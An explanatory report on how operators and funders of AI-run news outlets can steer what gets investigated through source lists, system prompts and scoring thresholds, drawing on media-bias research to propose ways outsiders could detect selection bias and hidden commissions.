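# Editorial Bias in AI-Run Publications: How Operators and Funders Can Steer What Gets Investigated, and How to Detect It

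## How an automated publication works and where its operators can steer it

An automated publication is an outlet in which AI systems do most of the work of reporters and editors: selecting, researching, writing and checking stories. People in the trade often call such an outlet an AI-native newsroom. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) puts their number at about 30 worldwide, based on Jindex.ai, a database of AI projects built by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya. The outlets Kahn looked at are small, and at least two have a single person on staff.

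The operator of an automated publication is the person or organisation that builds the system and gives it its standing instructions. The funder is whoever pays for it, openly or not, and may also be the operator. Newspaper owners have always been able to put pressure on coverage, but reporters in a conventional newsroom notice when they do, and sometimes object or leak. At an automated outlet, a change of direction may take one edited line of text that no employee ever reads. Whether operators and funders can use that power to choose what gets investigated, and how outsiders would find out, depends first on how the system works.

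### The parts of the system

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next, then trained further by its developer to follow instructions. A system prompt is standing text that an operator places before everything else the model reads. It can set a role, subject or tone, or list things to avoid, and readers of the finished article normally cannot see it. An AI agent is a language model that takes several steps by itself, such as running a search, reading the results, choosing the next search, and perhaps sending an email or writing a draft. Outlets often chain together agents with different instructions, so the "reporter" and the "editor" may be the same model under two system prompts.

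Scholars studied how news stories are chosen long before software did the choosing. For *The "Gate Keeper"* (1950), David Manning White persuaded the wire editor of an American newspaper to keep every agency item he rejected for a week and write his reason on it. The editor rejected about nine tenths of the copy, and White found many of the reasons highly subjective. White was studying this selection, known as gatekeeping, while Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw studied the audience in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential campaign, then compared the answers with the emphasis the news media had given each issue. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.96. The correlation can't show whether the media led voters or followed them, but McCombs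 and Shaw's term "agenda-setting" caught on. It refers to the idea that coverage may do more to decide which subjects people think about than what they conclude. White needed the editor's cooperation to see the rejected items, whereas an automated outlet can log every rejection with a score, though the operator keeps the log.

### One story through RuntimeWire

RuntimeWire is an American site about startups and AI. The technologist Ryan Merket founded it in May 2026, runs it as editor-in-chief and puts his name on every article. Its best-known story is from August 2026. At Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI staff gave new details of an incident in which more than 1,200 of the company's AI agents had communicated with one another and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. RuntimeWire had nobody at the conference. In *When an AI news site breaks a story*, Roush (2026)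 quotes WIRED's Kate Knibbs as saying that RuntimeWire published more than three hours before WIRED, which was itself among the quickest to cover the story.

A story normally enters through monitoring. *How I Built RuntimeWire* (Merket, 2026) describes a program that wakes every 30 seconds and checks which sources are due for a visit. The sources include RSS feeds (machine-readable lists of a site's newest items), web pages, lists of accounts on X, and Threads. When the program picks up a post on X, it collects the author's whole thread, up to about 50 posts, so a startup founder's announcement arrives with all the context the founder chose to give. Each item then gets a rough label such as funding, products or founder moves. The operator can steer this step through the source list and the topic list. If none of the listed sources mentions an event, no later step is likely to find it. A source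 list heavy with one company's critics will bring in more complaints about that company than a balanced list would, even if every later step is fair.

Merket supplied the Black Hat story himself. He told Kahn that he spotted the disclosure in a live transcript of the presentation and fed it to the system. *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?* (Wright, 2026), citing WIRED, gives a slightly different account, in which he passed the system a link to the presentation while it was streaming. Either way, the operator can manually give the agents any subject. Because every article carries the same byline, readers cannot tell from it whether the program found a story or Merket supplied it.

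The system next chooses what to cover. In the version Merket described in May 2026, each round takes up to 25 candidates, discards anything older than about 48 hours and gives the rest to a small, fast OpenAI model with a system prompt. He calls this agent the assignment editor and writes that he tuned it harder than any other. It separates stories from noise, for example by flagging news of a funding round differently from a rewrite of yesterday's press release. The operator controls the prompt, the scoring rules and the age limit, and the age limit alone tilts the site towards announcements and away from slower stories. A slant would be hardest to see from outside at this step, because rejected candidates leave no trace on the site. The assignment editor mattered less than usual for the Black Hat story, because Merket decided that the disclosure was newsworthy.

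The agents then searched, comparing the transcript with the list of speakers, official materials and existing records of the incident. An operator can shape this step through standing instructions about what to look for, which databases to open and when to stop. Small differences in these instructions can change what a search finds, as a later section explains. The same agents searching the same records would find different things if told to confirm a company's disclosure than if told to find everything discreditable about the company.

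A newspaper would usually ask the subject of a critical story for comment at this point. An agent with an email account can do the same, and its operator decides whom it contacts, what it asks, how long it waits and whether a reply can change the draft. Here, the first version was published six minutes after Merket's input, which left hardly any time for a reply. Omitting this step was easier to defend here than it would be elsewhere, because the facts came from OpenAI's own staff speaking in public. Forkast, an outlet covering AI agents and the businesses around them, skips the step by design. Its agents conduct no interviews and work only from published documents, public statements and data, according to its *AI Use Policy*.

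Operators also control drafting through the system prompt, which can set length, tone, headline style and how much background to include. Wright found the Black Hat article flat and mechanical, a play-by-play with no investigative depth. A flat tone can reassure readers that nobody is promoting a view, but the tone depends on the operator's instructions, and an operator could as easily ask for indignation.

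Drafts then go through automated checks. Merket told Kahn that RuntimeWire holds a story if the evidence is thin or if the system cannot verify the account or attribute a central fact. Other outlets score their drafts. At Forkast, an "editor-mind" scores each draft on structural significance, sourcing strength, editorial differentiation and analytical depth, and a draft that scores below 80 points goes back for revision or is dropped. Moj Kraj, a Croatian outlet that covers more than 124 localities from over 2,000 sources, publishes only 20 to 30 of its roughly 100 daily drafts. The rest miss the threshold on a score that includes neutrality, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*, an AI-drafted and human-edited summary of Kahn's reporting. Whoever writes the scoring rules and sets the pass mark decides which drafts can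 be published.

Checks of this kind are useful for catching invented quotations and unsupported claims, but they are poorly suited to catching a bad reason for choosing the subject. An accurate, well-sourced article about a company that the operator's funder wants to damage would meet all three of RuntimeWire's conditions. Forkast's "structural significance" criterion does cover whether a subject deserves attention, but the result depends on how somebody has defined significance.

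The last step is release. Merket usually reads a story before it appears, but when the agents rate its legal risk as low, the AI editor publishes it and he reads it afterwards. This rule helps protect the operator against lawsuits, but a story can be slanted without giving anyone grounds to sue. RuntimeWire also turns some of its articles into videos, podcast episodes and an email recap. An operator who decides which articles get that treatment controls how prominent a subject is, as a front-page editor does. The site's ethics page, which Wright quotes, says that "the pipeline starts and ends with people", while Merket's own post about the site was subtitled "A One-Person, Mostly-Autonomous AI Newsroom". Both descriptions can be true if "people" means Merket alone and he exercises control mainly through the settings.

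Merket acknowledges this openly. He told Kahn that his editorial responsibility "begins before an article even exists" and includes building the system, choosing its priorities, setting its standards, deciding what it may publish automatically and designing the safeguards that stop it. These are largely the same places where an operator could steer a publication.

### Redazione Zero and its charter

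AI makes the daily editorial decisions at Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site. Its publisher, the software developer and entrepreneur Emilio Salmeri, does not select, review or approve stories before they appear. Every morning two agents, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, separately gather news, and automated checks filter the results. The system then selects and writes stories under an editorial charter published on the site. Separate AI verifiers check the articles and can block publication. Finally, an AI editor writes an editorial explaining the day's choices.

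Salmeri now influences coverage through the charter, which bans crime and court reporting altogether, prohibits medical advice and dosage information, and requires that minors never be identifiable. He told Kahn that the rules are strictest where his own responsibility is greatest. That motive is plausible, because a false report that someone committed a crime is about the most damaging error a site without human editors could make. Read literally, though, the one-sentence ban on crime and court reporting covers a minister's corruption trial as well as a burglary, so it removes from the outlet's research agenda a whole field in which journalists hold powerful people to account.

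Unlike a private settings file, this sentence is visible to readers. They can also challenge an article and get an answer within 48 hours, and Salmeri has the final say on whether to correct an article or take it down. Abu-Fadel quotes him as saying that the system "does not rule on its own conduct". The site has published four corrections, one over a misinterpreted fact-check. Using models from two companies is also a modest safeguard, because a quirk in one is less likely to determine the whole day's list, but both gather news for a site whose rules one man wrote. The charter sets out what the agents ought to do, but only someone with access to the system prompts could confirm that the prompts match it. The daily editorial can't confirm this, because the same system produces it.

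Forkast's arrangement resembles Salmeri's, but Forkast makes a stronger claim about its founder's role. The outlet has no human writers, editors or fact-checkers, and the founder, whom Forkast calls the steward, provides strategic direction and funding but "does not make editorial calls". The policy also rules out coverage decisions made under commercial pressure. At a newspaper, the distinction between direction and editorial calls matters because editors can resist a proprietor. Forkast's agents pitch, write and score according to rules they were given, and a steward who set the strategy would seldom need to intervene in an individual story. The policy lists the four scoring criteria but not who wrote them or who may change them.

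*Autonomous Editorial Systems and Computational Investigation with Artificial Intelligence* (Banafea, 2026) describes World Pulse Now, a system that organises other outlets' reporting into running stories. People define its goals, constraints and operating parameters but do not choose headlines, summaries or rankings at publication time. Language models interpret each incoming article, and the system converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups articles with similar embeddings. A group becomes a story only after it passes a threshold of density and coherence, so a single number can affect what gets covered. In Banafea's worked example, the system linked 12 articles from seven news organisations between 18 and 20 January 2026. It noted related reports on the first day and established a lasting story on the third.

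Such a rule keeps editors' whims out of the selection, but it also means that a subject only one newspaper pursues may never qualify, however important it is. Banafea gives no figure for the threshold. His "computational investigation" compares existing reports and collects no new evidence, so World Pulse Now's coverage reflects the interests of the outlets on its source list. Whoever changes the list or the threshold changes the agenda without choosing any story.

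### How much people review

Outlets differ in how much a human reviews before publication. Merket usually reads a RuntimeWire story before release, while Salmeri never does so at Redazione Zero. At Montreal's *Journal Métro*, the editor-in-chief, Olivier Robichaud, is the only human hire and verifies every AI draft before publication. *Tucson Daily Brief*, in Arizona, publishes routine summaries of other sites' feeds automatically, but its founder, Nicholas De Leon, edits and fact-checks every draft about a town hall meeting. He considers those drafts about 90% ready when they reach him. Abu-Fadel cautions that Kahn's feature did not independently audit the outlets' accuracy. Most of what is known about how the outlets work comes from the people who built them and has not been independently audited either.

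The most mixed case is Daily News, which Paul Allen, a cofounder of the genealogy site Ancestry.com, launched in October 2026. Anyone the company accepts can run a local paper and fill it with AI-written articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* reported that by early December the company had 45 titles, 34 with a human editor and 11 labeled "Automated edition". That is more than the 30 outlets in the entire Jindex count, so that count depends heavily on whether one counts companies or titles.

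Both the company and its editors can steer Daily News. The company supplies the agents and the raw material, which so far comes from Citizen Portal, another Allen venture that collects transcripts of public meetings and government documents. Editors pay at least $299 a month and can make as many or as few of the decisions as they like. Omar Billawala, a part-time contracts attorney, runs the papers for San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland and spends four to six hours a day talking to the agents by text or voice. He told Columbia Journalism Review that it was hard to stay objective: "Your own bias creeps in." To address this, the company uses an internal AI to score each article for newsworthiness, sources cited and political leaning. The scoring happens after publication, so unlike the thresholds at Moj Kraj and Forkast, it cannot keep an article off the site. Because the same company supplies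 all 45 titles, a change to its agents or source list could affect coverage in every one of those towns.

### Reporters at every stage: the BBC's Haystack

Journalists can also openly direct agents at each step of this work. BBC Eye, the BBC's investigative documentary unit, built a system called Haystack to investigate Russian nationalist vigilantes and described it in the Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system*. The reporters started with a list of more than ten nationalist and far-right groups they wanted to investigate. One agent collected 10,000 social media posts from those groups. Others produced 55,000 assessments of the posts for signals such as anti-migrant raids or expressions of violence against minorities, and answered questions about the results in plain language. Team members then reviewed the evidence behind the leads by hand.

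The team had considered a more automated version, in which one complex prompt would start collection, assessment and analysis in a single run, but decided against it. Asking the reporter for instructions at every stage, including which posts to assess and how many, made the models less likely to guess or do something unintended. Wording also affected the leads, which were less precise when reporters asked whether a post described a raid and offered graded answers from "definitely" to "definitely not" than when they allowed only "yes", "no" and "not sure".

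The BBC team chose the groups Haystack would investigate. Choosing targets this way could bias an automated publication, but the team already had interviews with over a dozen people, including migrants and members of the largest group, and had seen financial documents suggesting that foundations run by figures close to the Kremlin had funded that group. They also publicly disclosed that they had picked the groups themselves and described what they asked the agents to find. Still, the software would accept any list of targets. The team designed it to work with "any type of investigation", and they initially had difficulty getting the supervisor agent, which assigns tasks to the other agents, to follow a journalist's direction reliably. They solved this with examples of correct behaviour and by having the system ask clarifying questions when an instruction was unclear.

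## Bias by selection, by framing and by falsehood

An operator's settings can lead an automated publication to mislead its readers in three ways. The system may state something false. It may frame a true story with wording, order or context that pushes readers towards a judgement. Or it may show selection bias, choosing subjects and facts so that accurate, soberly written articles add up to a wrong picture. Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Media Bias Detector* that selection and framing can both slant coverage without any statement that would fail a fact check.

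An outsider needs different evidence to detect each kind of bias. A reliable record is enough to expose a false claim, and reading an article beside its sources can expose framing. The outsider has to know what the outlet left out to find selection bias.

### How researchers divide up bias

*Media bias in presidential elections* (D'Alessio and Allen, 2000) looked at three kinds of partisan bias. Gatekeeping bias is a preference for stories from one party, coverage bias is an unequal amount of coverage, and statement bias is more favourable treatment of one side. In business reporting, gatekeeping bias would affect which companies' lawsuits become articles, and coverage bias would affect how many articles each company gets. Both are bias by selection, while statement bias is mostly bias by framing.

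D'Alessio and Allen pooled 59 quantitative studies of American presidential campaigns since 1948. They found no significant bias in newspapers as an industry, almost none in newsmagazines, and small, probably insubstantial coverage and statement biases in television network news. These averages are weak evidence about any one outlet, because papers that lean in opposite directions cancel out.

Unlike that scheme, the one economists use includes falsehood. In *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) treat a reporting strategy as a rule that turns the facts an outlet has gathered into the report it publishes. They call it distortion when the report could have repeated the facts but does not. *Another view of news bias as selling point* gives a simple case, in which unemployment is 6% but one outlet reports 5% and its rival 7%. Gentzkow and colleagues call it filtering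 when the report cannot hold all the facts, so the outlet selects or summarises. They illustrate this with the opening paragraphs of three reports on a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra, which included different details that could all be true. Only Fox News mentioned that American forces had captured eight Iraqis, only the *New York Times* reported Iraqi anger at the United States, and only Al Jazeera mentioned civilian bodies at the hospital.

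This scheme counts some omissions as distortion. An outlet that knows about a scandal, is free to report it and keeps quiet is hiding information, whereas one that leaves out facts for lack of space is filtering. Lack of space is a weak excuse for an automated publication that can draft a hundred articles a day. But the economists' definition covers only facts the outlet has already gathered. An agent told to look only for damaging material may never gather the favourable facts, and its operator can then truthfully say that the outlet hid nothing it knew.

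*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White et al., 2019) distinguishes two kinds of bias within an article. Lexical bias comes from the choice of words, and informational bias comes from the choice of content. The paper's dataset, BASIL, covers 100 events, each reported by Fox News, the *New York Times* and *Huffington Post*. One Fox article said Democratic presidential candidates "wasted no time" demanding the release of a report, a phrase an editor could replace without changing the meaning. The article also mentioned that the candidates were using petitions to collect email addresses. That detail makes the demand look self-serving however neutrally it is worded, though it would be harmless in an article about campaign methods.

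The annotators marked 1,249 passages of informational bias and 478 of lexical bias. Almost half of the informational bias appeared in quotations, where an outlet can let someone else voice the opinion. These counts depend heavily on judgement. Before pairs of annotators discussed their differences, their markings overlapped poorly, scoring 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When they disagreed about whether a detail was relevant background or slant, they checked whether the other two outlets had included it.

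Language models also struggle to judge slant from the text alone. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, gave nine models 12,000 political articles, evenly split between left, right and center. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the right label 48% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Newer models may do better, but a high score for factual accuracy still would not show that a model's framing is neutral. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, graded four newer models' answers to political questions. GPT-5.5 made no false claim in 91.1% of its answers but passed the neutrality test in only 74.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 did better on neutrality, at 82.2%, but much worse on accuracy, at 58.9%.

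### Ten true facts about one company

Suppose the public record contains ten facts about a home battery maker, all true and equally important. Five are unfavourable: a regulator fined the company, a former manager sued it, it recalled a product, its auditor resigned, and it delivered orders months late. The other five are favourable. Its batteries catch fire less often than any competitor's, it passed its last three safety inspections, it refunded every customer after the recall, it raised wages, and it pays its suppliers on time. An outlet publishes five articles, one on each unfavourable fact.

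If a favourable fact counts as +1 and an unfavourable one as −1, the whole record averages 0, while the published part averages −1, the lowest possible score. A fact-checker who opened all five articles would rate every one true, and so would the automated checks at the outlets described earlier, which examine one draft at a time. An editor could then remove every loaded word, changing "slapped with a fine" to "fined", without changing the average.

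More careful reading would not help either, because the outlet would publish the same five articles whether the company had no favourable facts or ninety-five. Any test that uses only the articles must therefore give the same result for a terrible company, a mixed one and an excellent one. To tell them apart, somebody has to check the record for what the outlet did not print.

Professional fact-checkers would probably never check the five articles, because they mostly pick claims that look false. According to *Fact-check? True!* (2026), only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's rated a claim true or mostly true, although roughly half of the posts that social media users questioned were accurate. True stories can also mislead on a large scale. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) describes a study of Facebook in which factual but vaccine-sceptical posts discouraged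 vaccination more than outright falsehoods did, because far more people saw them. According to MIT Sloan, one *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID vaccination got more than six times as many views as all flagged misinformation combined.

Readers could in principle correct for a one-sided selection. If they knew that ten facts existed and that the outlet printed all the bad ones and none of the good ones, they could infer from five printed facts that the other five were good. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people do this. Participants had to estimate the average of six numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess and held back most or all of the others. All participants had passed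 a quiz on this rule, yet many just averaged the numbers on the screen. A reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut the error by about half. Readers of a news site are worse off than Enke's participants, since they know neither the outlet's rule nor how many facts are missing.

Omission is easier to prove when the missing fact comes from a source the article cites. The Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Verstöße gegen die Sorgfaltspflicht und den Opferschutz* (2024), a list of reprimands from the German press council, includes one for the news site FAZ.NET. Its article cited a survey to support a complaint that public broadcasting did not represent the country's diversity. The article correctly reported that only half of respondents found the programmes of ARD, a public broadcaster, politically balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left, but it left out the 19% who thought they leaned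 conservative. The council ruled this a serious breach of journalistic care. It only had to compare the article with the survey to find the omission, whereas the battery company's good safety record might be in a database that none of the five articles mentions.

AI tools for detecting omissions face the same limit. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news into eight types, including missing background, comparisons and viewpoints. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that open models often failed to compare a news preview with the full story even when given both, though with extra training a small model matched or outperformed one about thirty times its size. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) uses other outlets' reports of the same event to establish which facts mattered. These methods help assess coverage of an event that an outlet has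 chosen, but they cannot show that it should have covered a different event or company.

Galeazzi, Peruzzi and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Hidden Agenda*, found the same weakness in ratings of whole outlets. They collected about 350,000 items on vaccines from 682 Italian outlets between 2016 and 2021, and classified each by the event it covered (good, bad or neutral news for vaccination) and separately by the attitude it conveyed. Fact-checking organisations' labels of "reliable" and "questionable" reflected the outlets' attitudes well but their choice of events less accurately. Most reliable outlets were fairly balanced, but a small group with a strong pro-science position covered good news about vaccines heavily and bad news very little. Among reliable outlets as a whole, slanted selection was only weakly linked to slanted attitude, so a neutral attitude is poor evidence that an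 outlet chooses events fairly.

### Biased compared with what?

Judging that an outlet covers a company too much requires a standard for how much coverage would be right. Readers' impressions cannot supply that standard, because they vary with readers' own politics. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites a 2018 survey in which 22% of respondents thought the BBC leaned left and 18% thought it leaned right. Among left-wing respondents, 41% saw a right-wing bias and 9% a left-wing one. Among right-wing respondents, 50% saw a left-wing bias and 14% a right-wing one.

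Several more objective baselines are available, but they can give very different results. Suppose two ferry companies, Alder and Birch, carry the same number of passengers. In one year, inspectors record two safety breaches at Alder and eight at Birch, all equally dangerous, so Birch behaves worse. By luck, Birch's breaches injured only three people, while one of Alder's started a fire that injured twelve. Other news outlets followed the fire and ran nine articles about Alder for every one about Birch. An automated publication plans ten articles on ferry safety.

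| Baseline | Articles on Alder | Articles on Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | 5 | 5 |
| In proportion to breaches | 2 | 8 |
| In proportion to injuries | 8 | 2 |
| In line with other outlets | 9 | 1 |
| In proportion to public interest | No fixed number | No fixed number |

Equal coverage makes sense for two candidates seeking the same office, as in the campaigns D'Alessio and Allen studied. Equal coverage of companies would make a careless company and a more careful one look alike. Haider and colleagues describe a similar problem, false equivalence, in which journalists give equal treatment to plainly unequal views. False equivalence is hard to spot because it looks like neutrality.

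Coverage in proportion to events seems the natural choice for the ferries, and it works best where an official body already keeps a count. *The Gatekeeping Function* uses unemployment as its test case, comparing the distribution of news with that of information in the real world. News often fails this test, and Haider and colleagues cite research in which coverage of crime and health risks was unrelated to official rates or even moved in the opposite direction. But official counts have their own biases. If inspectors visited Birch four times as often as Alder, the eight breaches might reflect more visits rather than worse conduct. Investigative reporters also often look for things nobody has counted yet.

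Measuring by harm gives priority to people who were hurt, but it favors Birch for having been lucky. It ignores near misses, even though Birch's passengers face the greater risk next year. A public-interest standard can include near misses, along with matters such as whether a company receives public money, but it rarely specifies how much coverage is enough. Haider and colleagues accept that Hillary Clinton's private email server was arguably a matter of public interest before the 2016 presidential election. They still regard the *New York Times*'s ten front-page articles on it in eight days as an editorial choice to put that issue above all others. An operator with a grudge against Birch could likewise justify every article by pointing to passenger safety.

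Researchers often use other outlets as the baseline because published stories are easy to collect and ignored ones are not. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* describes how the political scientist Tim Groeling addressed this "unobserved population" problem by studying presidential approval polls, which television networks could run or withhold. *Fair and Balanced?* (Budak, Goel and Rao, 2016) mentions two related approaches. Puglisi and Snyder found that newspapers' coverage of political scandals varied with the candidates they endorsed, and Baum and Groeling tracked which news agency stories other outlets picked up. For their baseline, Galeazzi and colleagues used every vaccine-related event that at least one outlet in their sample had covered.

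This baseline counts against any outlet that finds a story everyone else missed, which is the purpose of investigative journalism. It also relies on outlets choosing their stories independently, so the 45 Daily News titles would look like 45 separate judgements even though one company supplies them all.

Either side can pick its baseline after seeing the coverage. If the publication ran eight articles about Birch, it could defend itself with the breach count, while Birch could use any of the other three numerical baselines to call the coverage a campaign.

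### Even-handed without being neutral

Some scholars conclude that no neutral selection exists. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that reporters must pick some facts over others and that every such choice involves evaluation, so there is "no such thing as purely objective reporting". Gentzkow and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a formal framework, in which one outlet can lean further right than another but calling an outlet unbiased makes sense only in special cases. They give no special status to a rule that always reports the average of the facts.

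Their reason is that different selections help different people. An honest report is at least as informative as a distorted one, whatever the reader wants to decide, but two selections of true facts usually can't be ranked this way. A bank considering a loan to the battery company might learn most from the five unfavourable facts, while a job applicant who has heard only complaints might learn more from the other five. On this view, an outlet that reports only corporate misconduct can be useful, as long as readers know its mission.

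The argument is sound, but it does not make every selection equally fair. An outlet can be even-handed without being neutral if it applies the same rule to everyone the rule covers. Suppose the ferry publication announces that it will investigate any operator with more than five recorded breaches in a year. Readers may disagree with this threshold, but they can check whether the outlet investigated every operator above it.

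The Batten School's *Batten's John Holbein suggests claims of ideological bias among the media may be overblown* reports on one such check, a test of more than 13,000 American journalists in 2017 and 2018 that found no gatekeeping bias. The political scientists who ran it looked at whether journalists' interest in a story changed with a candidate's politics, so they did not need to know how much coverage liberals or conservatives deserve.

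Written standards can also make judgements of neutrality repeatable. Wilde and colleagues concede that neutrality has no single definition, so they had senior experts write rules, such as correcting a loaded question without overcorrecting it. When other experts applied the rules to AI answers, their agreement reached 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on whether factual claims were true was only 0.39, mostly because the experts differed over how strictly to apply the standard. People can agree closely while applying a skewed rule, so high agreement shows only that the rules are clear. Wilde and colleagues accept that their rules are debatable, and they keep the full decision charts private. Because they grade answers one at a time, their result concerns framing more than the choice of subjects.

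An outlet can also write a rule that looks even-handed but fits only one target. "Ferry operators with more than five breaches and a terminal on the north shore" might describe only Birch. An outsider has to ask whom else the rule covers and whether the outlet adopted it before or after settling on Birch. That requires a comparison set, a list of similar companies or events against which to judge the outlet's choices. The list is most convincing when someone with no stake in the result draws it up before counting any articles.

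## A declared mission, a funder's interest and a hidden commission

An outlet can decide to investigate Birch before opening any inspection records and still be honest with its readers. Suppose three automated publications each devote eight of their ten ferry articles to Birch. Injured passengers run *Birch Watch*, which states on its front page that it exists to document the company's failings. The *Harbour Review* covers every ferry line and is funded by a foundation whose founder owns shares in Birch's rival, Alder, but the foundation never suggests stories or sees drafts. Alder secretly pays the *Coastal Inquirer* to find whatever will hurt Birch. The eight articles could be word-for-word identical on all three sites.

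*Birch Watch* has a declared mission. The *Harbour Review* has a funder with an interest in the coverage but no say in it. The *Coastal Inquirer* has a hidden commission, which is a search or campaign for a funder or client whose role the outlet conceals from readers. *Birch Watch* and the *Inquirer* both carry out directed searches, meaning that they start from a chosen target and look for damaging material, while most reporting starts from an event, a tip or a question. Readers of *Birch Watch* know this and can allow for it, but readers of the *Inquirer* may assume that it looked at every ferry line and found Birch to be the worst.

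Real outlets can be harder to classify. Alder could secretly fund *Birch Watch* while the passengers still believe they work for themselves. The *Harbour Review*'s foundation could stay out of editorial decisions for years and then ask for one story. At an automated outlet, fulfilling that request might take a single edit to the system prompt.

### Four tests and some hard cases

The first check is whether an article discloses who paid for it and what the payer stands to gain. Forbes fired its top editor in August 2026 over an undisclosed $6 million payment from the founder of one of the magazine's business partners, according to Pew Research Center's *Forbes fires top editor over secret payment* (2026). A secret payment of that size is alarming, but establishing a hidden commission would also require evidence of what the founder received in return.

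An outlet can also be open about its outlook while readers know little about its funder. Restoration News calls itself the news source for the "America First movement". Columbia Journalism Review reports that the site's funder, the right-wing nonprofit Restoration of America, took in more than $75 million in 2024 and spends much of its money on political projects and action committees. Readers would need to know about that spending to ask whether a given story was helping a campaign.

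A second test is who picks the stories. ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, does not accept money for specific stories, a rule that its executive Dick Tofel described to the American Press Institute as "a very important line to draw." Many nonprofits have a different rule. AJI, the institute behind the Washington news site NOTUS, follows an industry standard under which donors may support coverage of a topic but get no right to review or influence it. The narrower the topic, the more control the donor has. A donor who funds coverage of "ferry safety" lets the newsroom choose its target, but one who funds coverage of "safety on north shore routes" might leave it only Birch to investigate. At an automated publication, the test has to cover who wrote the source list, the system prompt and the scoring rules, even if that person never names a company.

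Another test is whether the outlet requires the same evidence to criticise its friends as its foes. Several people whom Restoration News wrote about told researchers at Columbia's Tow Center that nobody had asked them for comment first. That is poor practice in any case, but it would be evidence of a double standard only if the site contacted its allies before publishing criticism of them. *Birch Watch* never writes about Alder, so an outsider would have to compare how it treats evidence for and against Birch, for instance by checking whether it prints anonymous complaints more readily than signed inspection reports in the company's favour.

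The last test is whether the outlet will publish findings that clear its target. Texas Scorecard, a partisan site, has posted more than 100 stories mentioning Texas A&M University since 2022. According to an article cited by Columbia Journalism Review, the site has filed records requests for syllabi, funding figures and messages containing particular keywords, and the university's regents often use its coverage to pressure administrators. Searching messages for keywords looks like a directed search, though a legitimate watchdog might do the same. A story reporting that the site had read thousands of messages and found nothing wrong would count in its favour. The absence of such stories counts only slightly against it, because ordinary newsrooms also seldom report searches that find nothing. An operator who knew about this test could also publish an occasional favourable article as cover.

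The tests of disclosure and story choice depend on contracts, emails and settings that outsiders rarely see, so readers of the *Coastal Inquirer* can't know that it fails both. They can apply the tests of equal evidence and clearing material to its published work, but the results are less certain.

### Owners, advertisers and readers

Studies of human-run media help show how often money changes coverage. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, 2010) measured the slant of 433 American daily newspapers by comparing their wording with that of members of Congress, such as whether they used the Republicans' "death tax" or the Democrats' "estate tax". The politics of people in a newspaper's market explained about 20% of the variation in slant, while the owner's identity explained far less.

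This is good evidence that owners in general follow their customers, but it is based on wording. A count of phrases would not show that an owner had killed an investigation into a business partner. An average over hundreds of papers, most of which had to sell copies to survive, is also weak evidence about the occasional owner who cares more about politics than sales.

Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain studied such an owner in *Local News and National Politics* (2019). Sinclair Broadcast Group, a television company known for conservative commentary, bought a group of local stations in 2017. Using transcripts from 743 stations, they compared the newly bought stations with others in the same markets, before and after the sale. National politics' share of coverage rose by about 3 percentage points at the newly bought stations, an increase of roughly a quarter, mostly replacing coverage of local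 politics. Those stations' slant also moved to the right by about one standard deviation. A change in local demand is an unlikely explanation, because competing stations served the same viewers and had the same events to cover. The newly bought stations also lost a few viewers relative to their competitors.

The two studies are compatible, because reader demand restrains an owner who needs readers' money, and Sinclair could apparently bear a small loss. According to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group, Tofel has argued that donors to nonprofit newsrooms resemble advertisers more than owners, and that the greater worry is whether editors will risk upsetting their readers. His view makes sense for a newsroom that depends on readers' donations, but it would not apply to an automated publication with one patron and low running costs, which could lose every reader and keep publishing.

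Advertisers have no formal say in coverage, which makes them a useful comparison for funders like the *Harbour Review*'s foundation. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante and colleagues studied how American newspapers covered car safety recalls. Recalls are officially listed, so the researchers could see which ones each paper ignored. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised in them more regularly over the previous two years, and the gap was wider for more serious recalls. Competition from other newspapers reduced the gap.

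Beattie and colleagues' finding does not depend on a carmaker having called an editor. Newspapers may have known which companies paid them. A funder with no say over coverage can therefore still affect it, even if the funder truthfully states that it never interfered.

### What foundations change

Charitable foundations often want to change what the public knows about, which is one reason they fund journalism. NYU Journalism Projects' *Fixing the Nonprofit Model* cites an American Press Institute survey, which found that more than half of the funders it sampled made media grants to advance specific agendas. Patrick Ferrucci and Jacob Nelson compared foundations with twentieth-century advertisers and saw one important difference. Newsrooms had long treated advertisers' influence on stories as unethical, whereas foundation money, in words that Nieman Lab (2020) quotes, "is often premised on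 editorial influence". They meant that grants come with expectations about the work newsrooms will do, which is less crude than a car dealer threatening to pull an advertisement.

Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright reached a similar view of international nonprofit news in *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019). From 74 interviews with journalists and funders, they found that the big foundations did not try to dictate content directly, but that their money still steered reporters towards longer pieces in a few broad subject areas and towards new tasks outside reporting. Interviews are a weak way to detect improper pressure, since neither side has much reason to admit it, but they are well suited to finding a general influence on the research agenda, meaning the subjects and targets an outlet spends its effort on.

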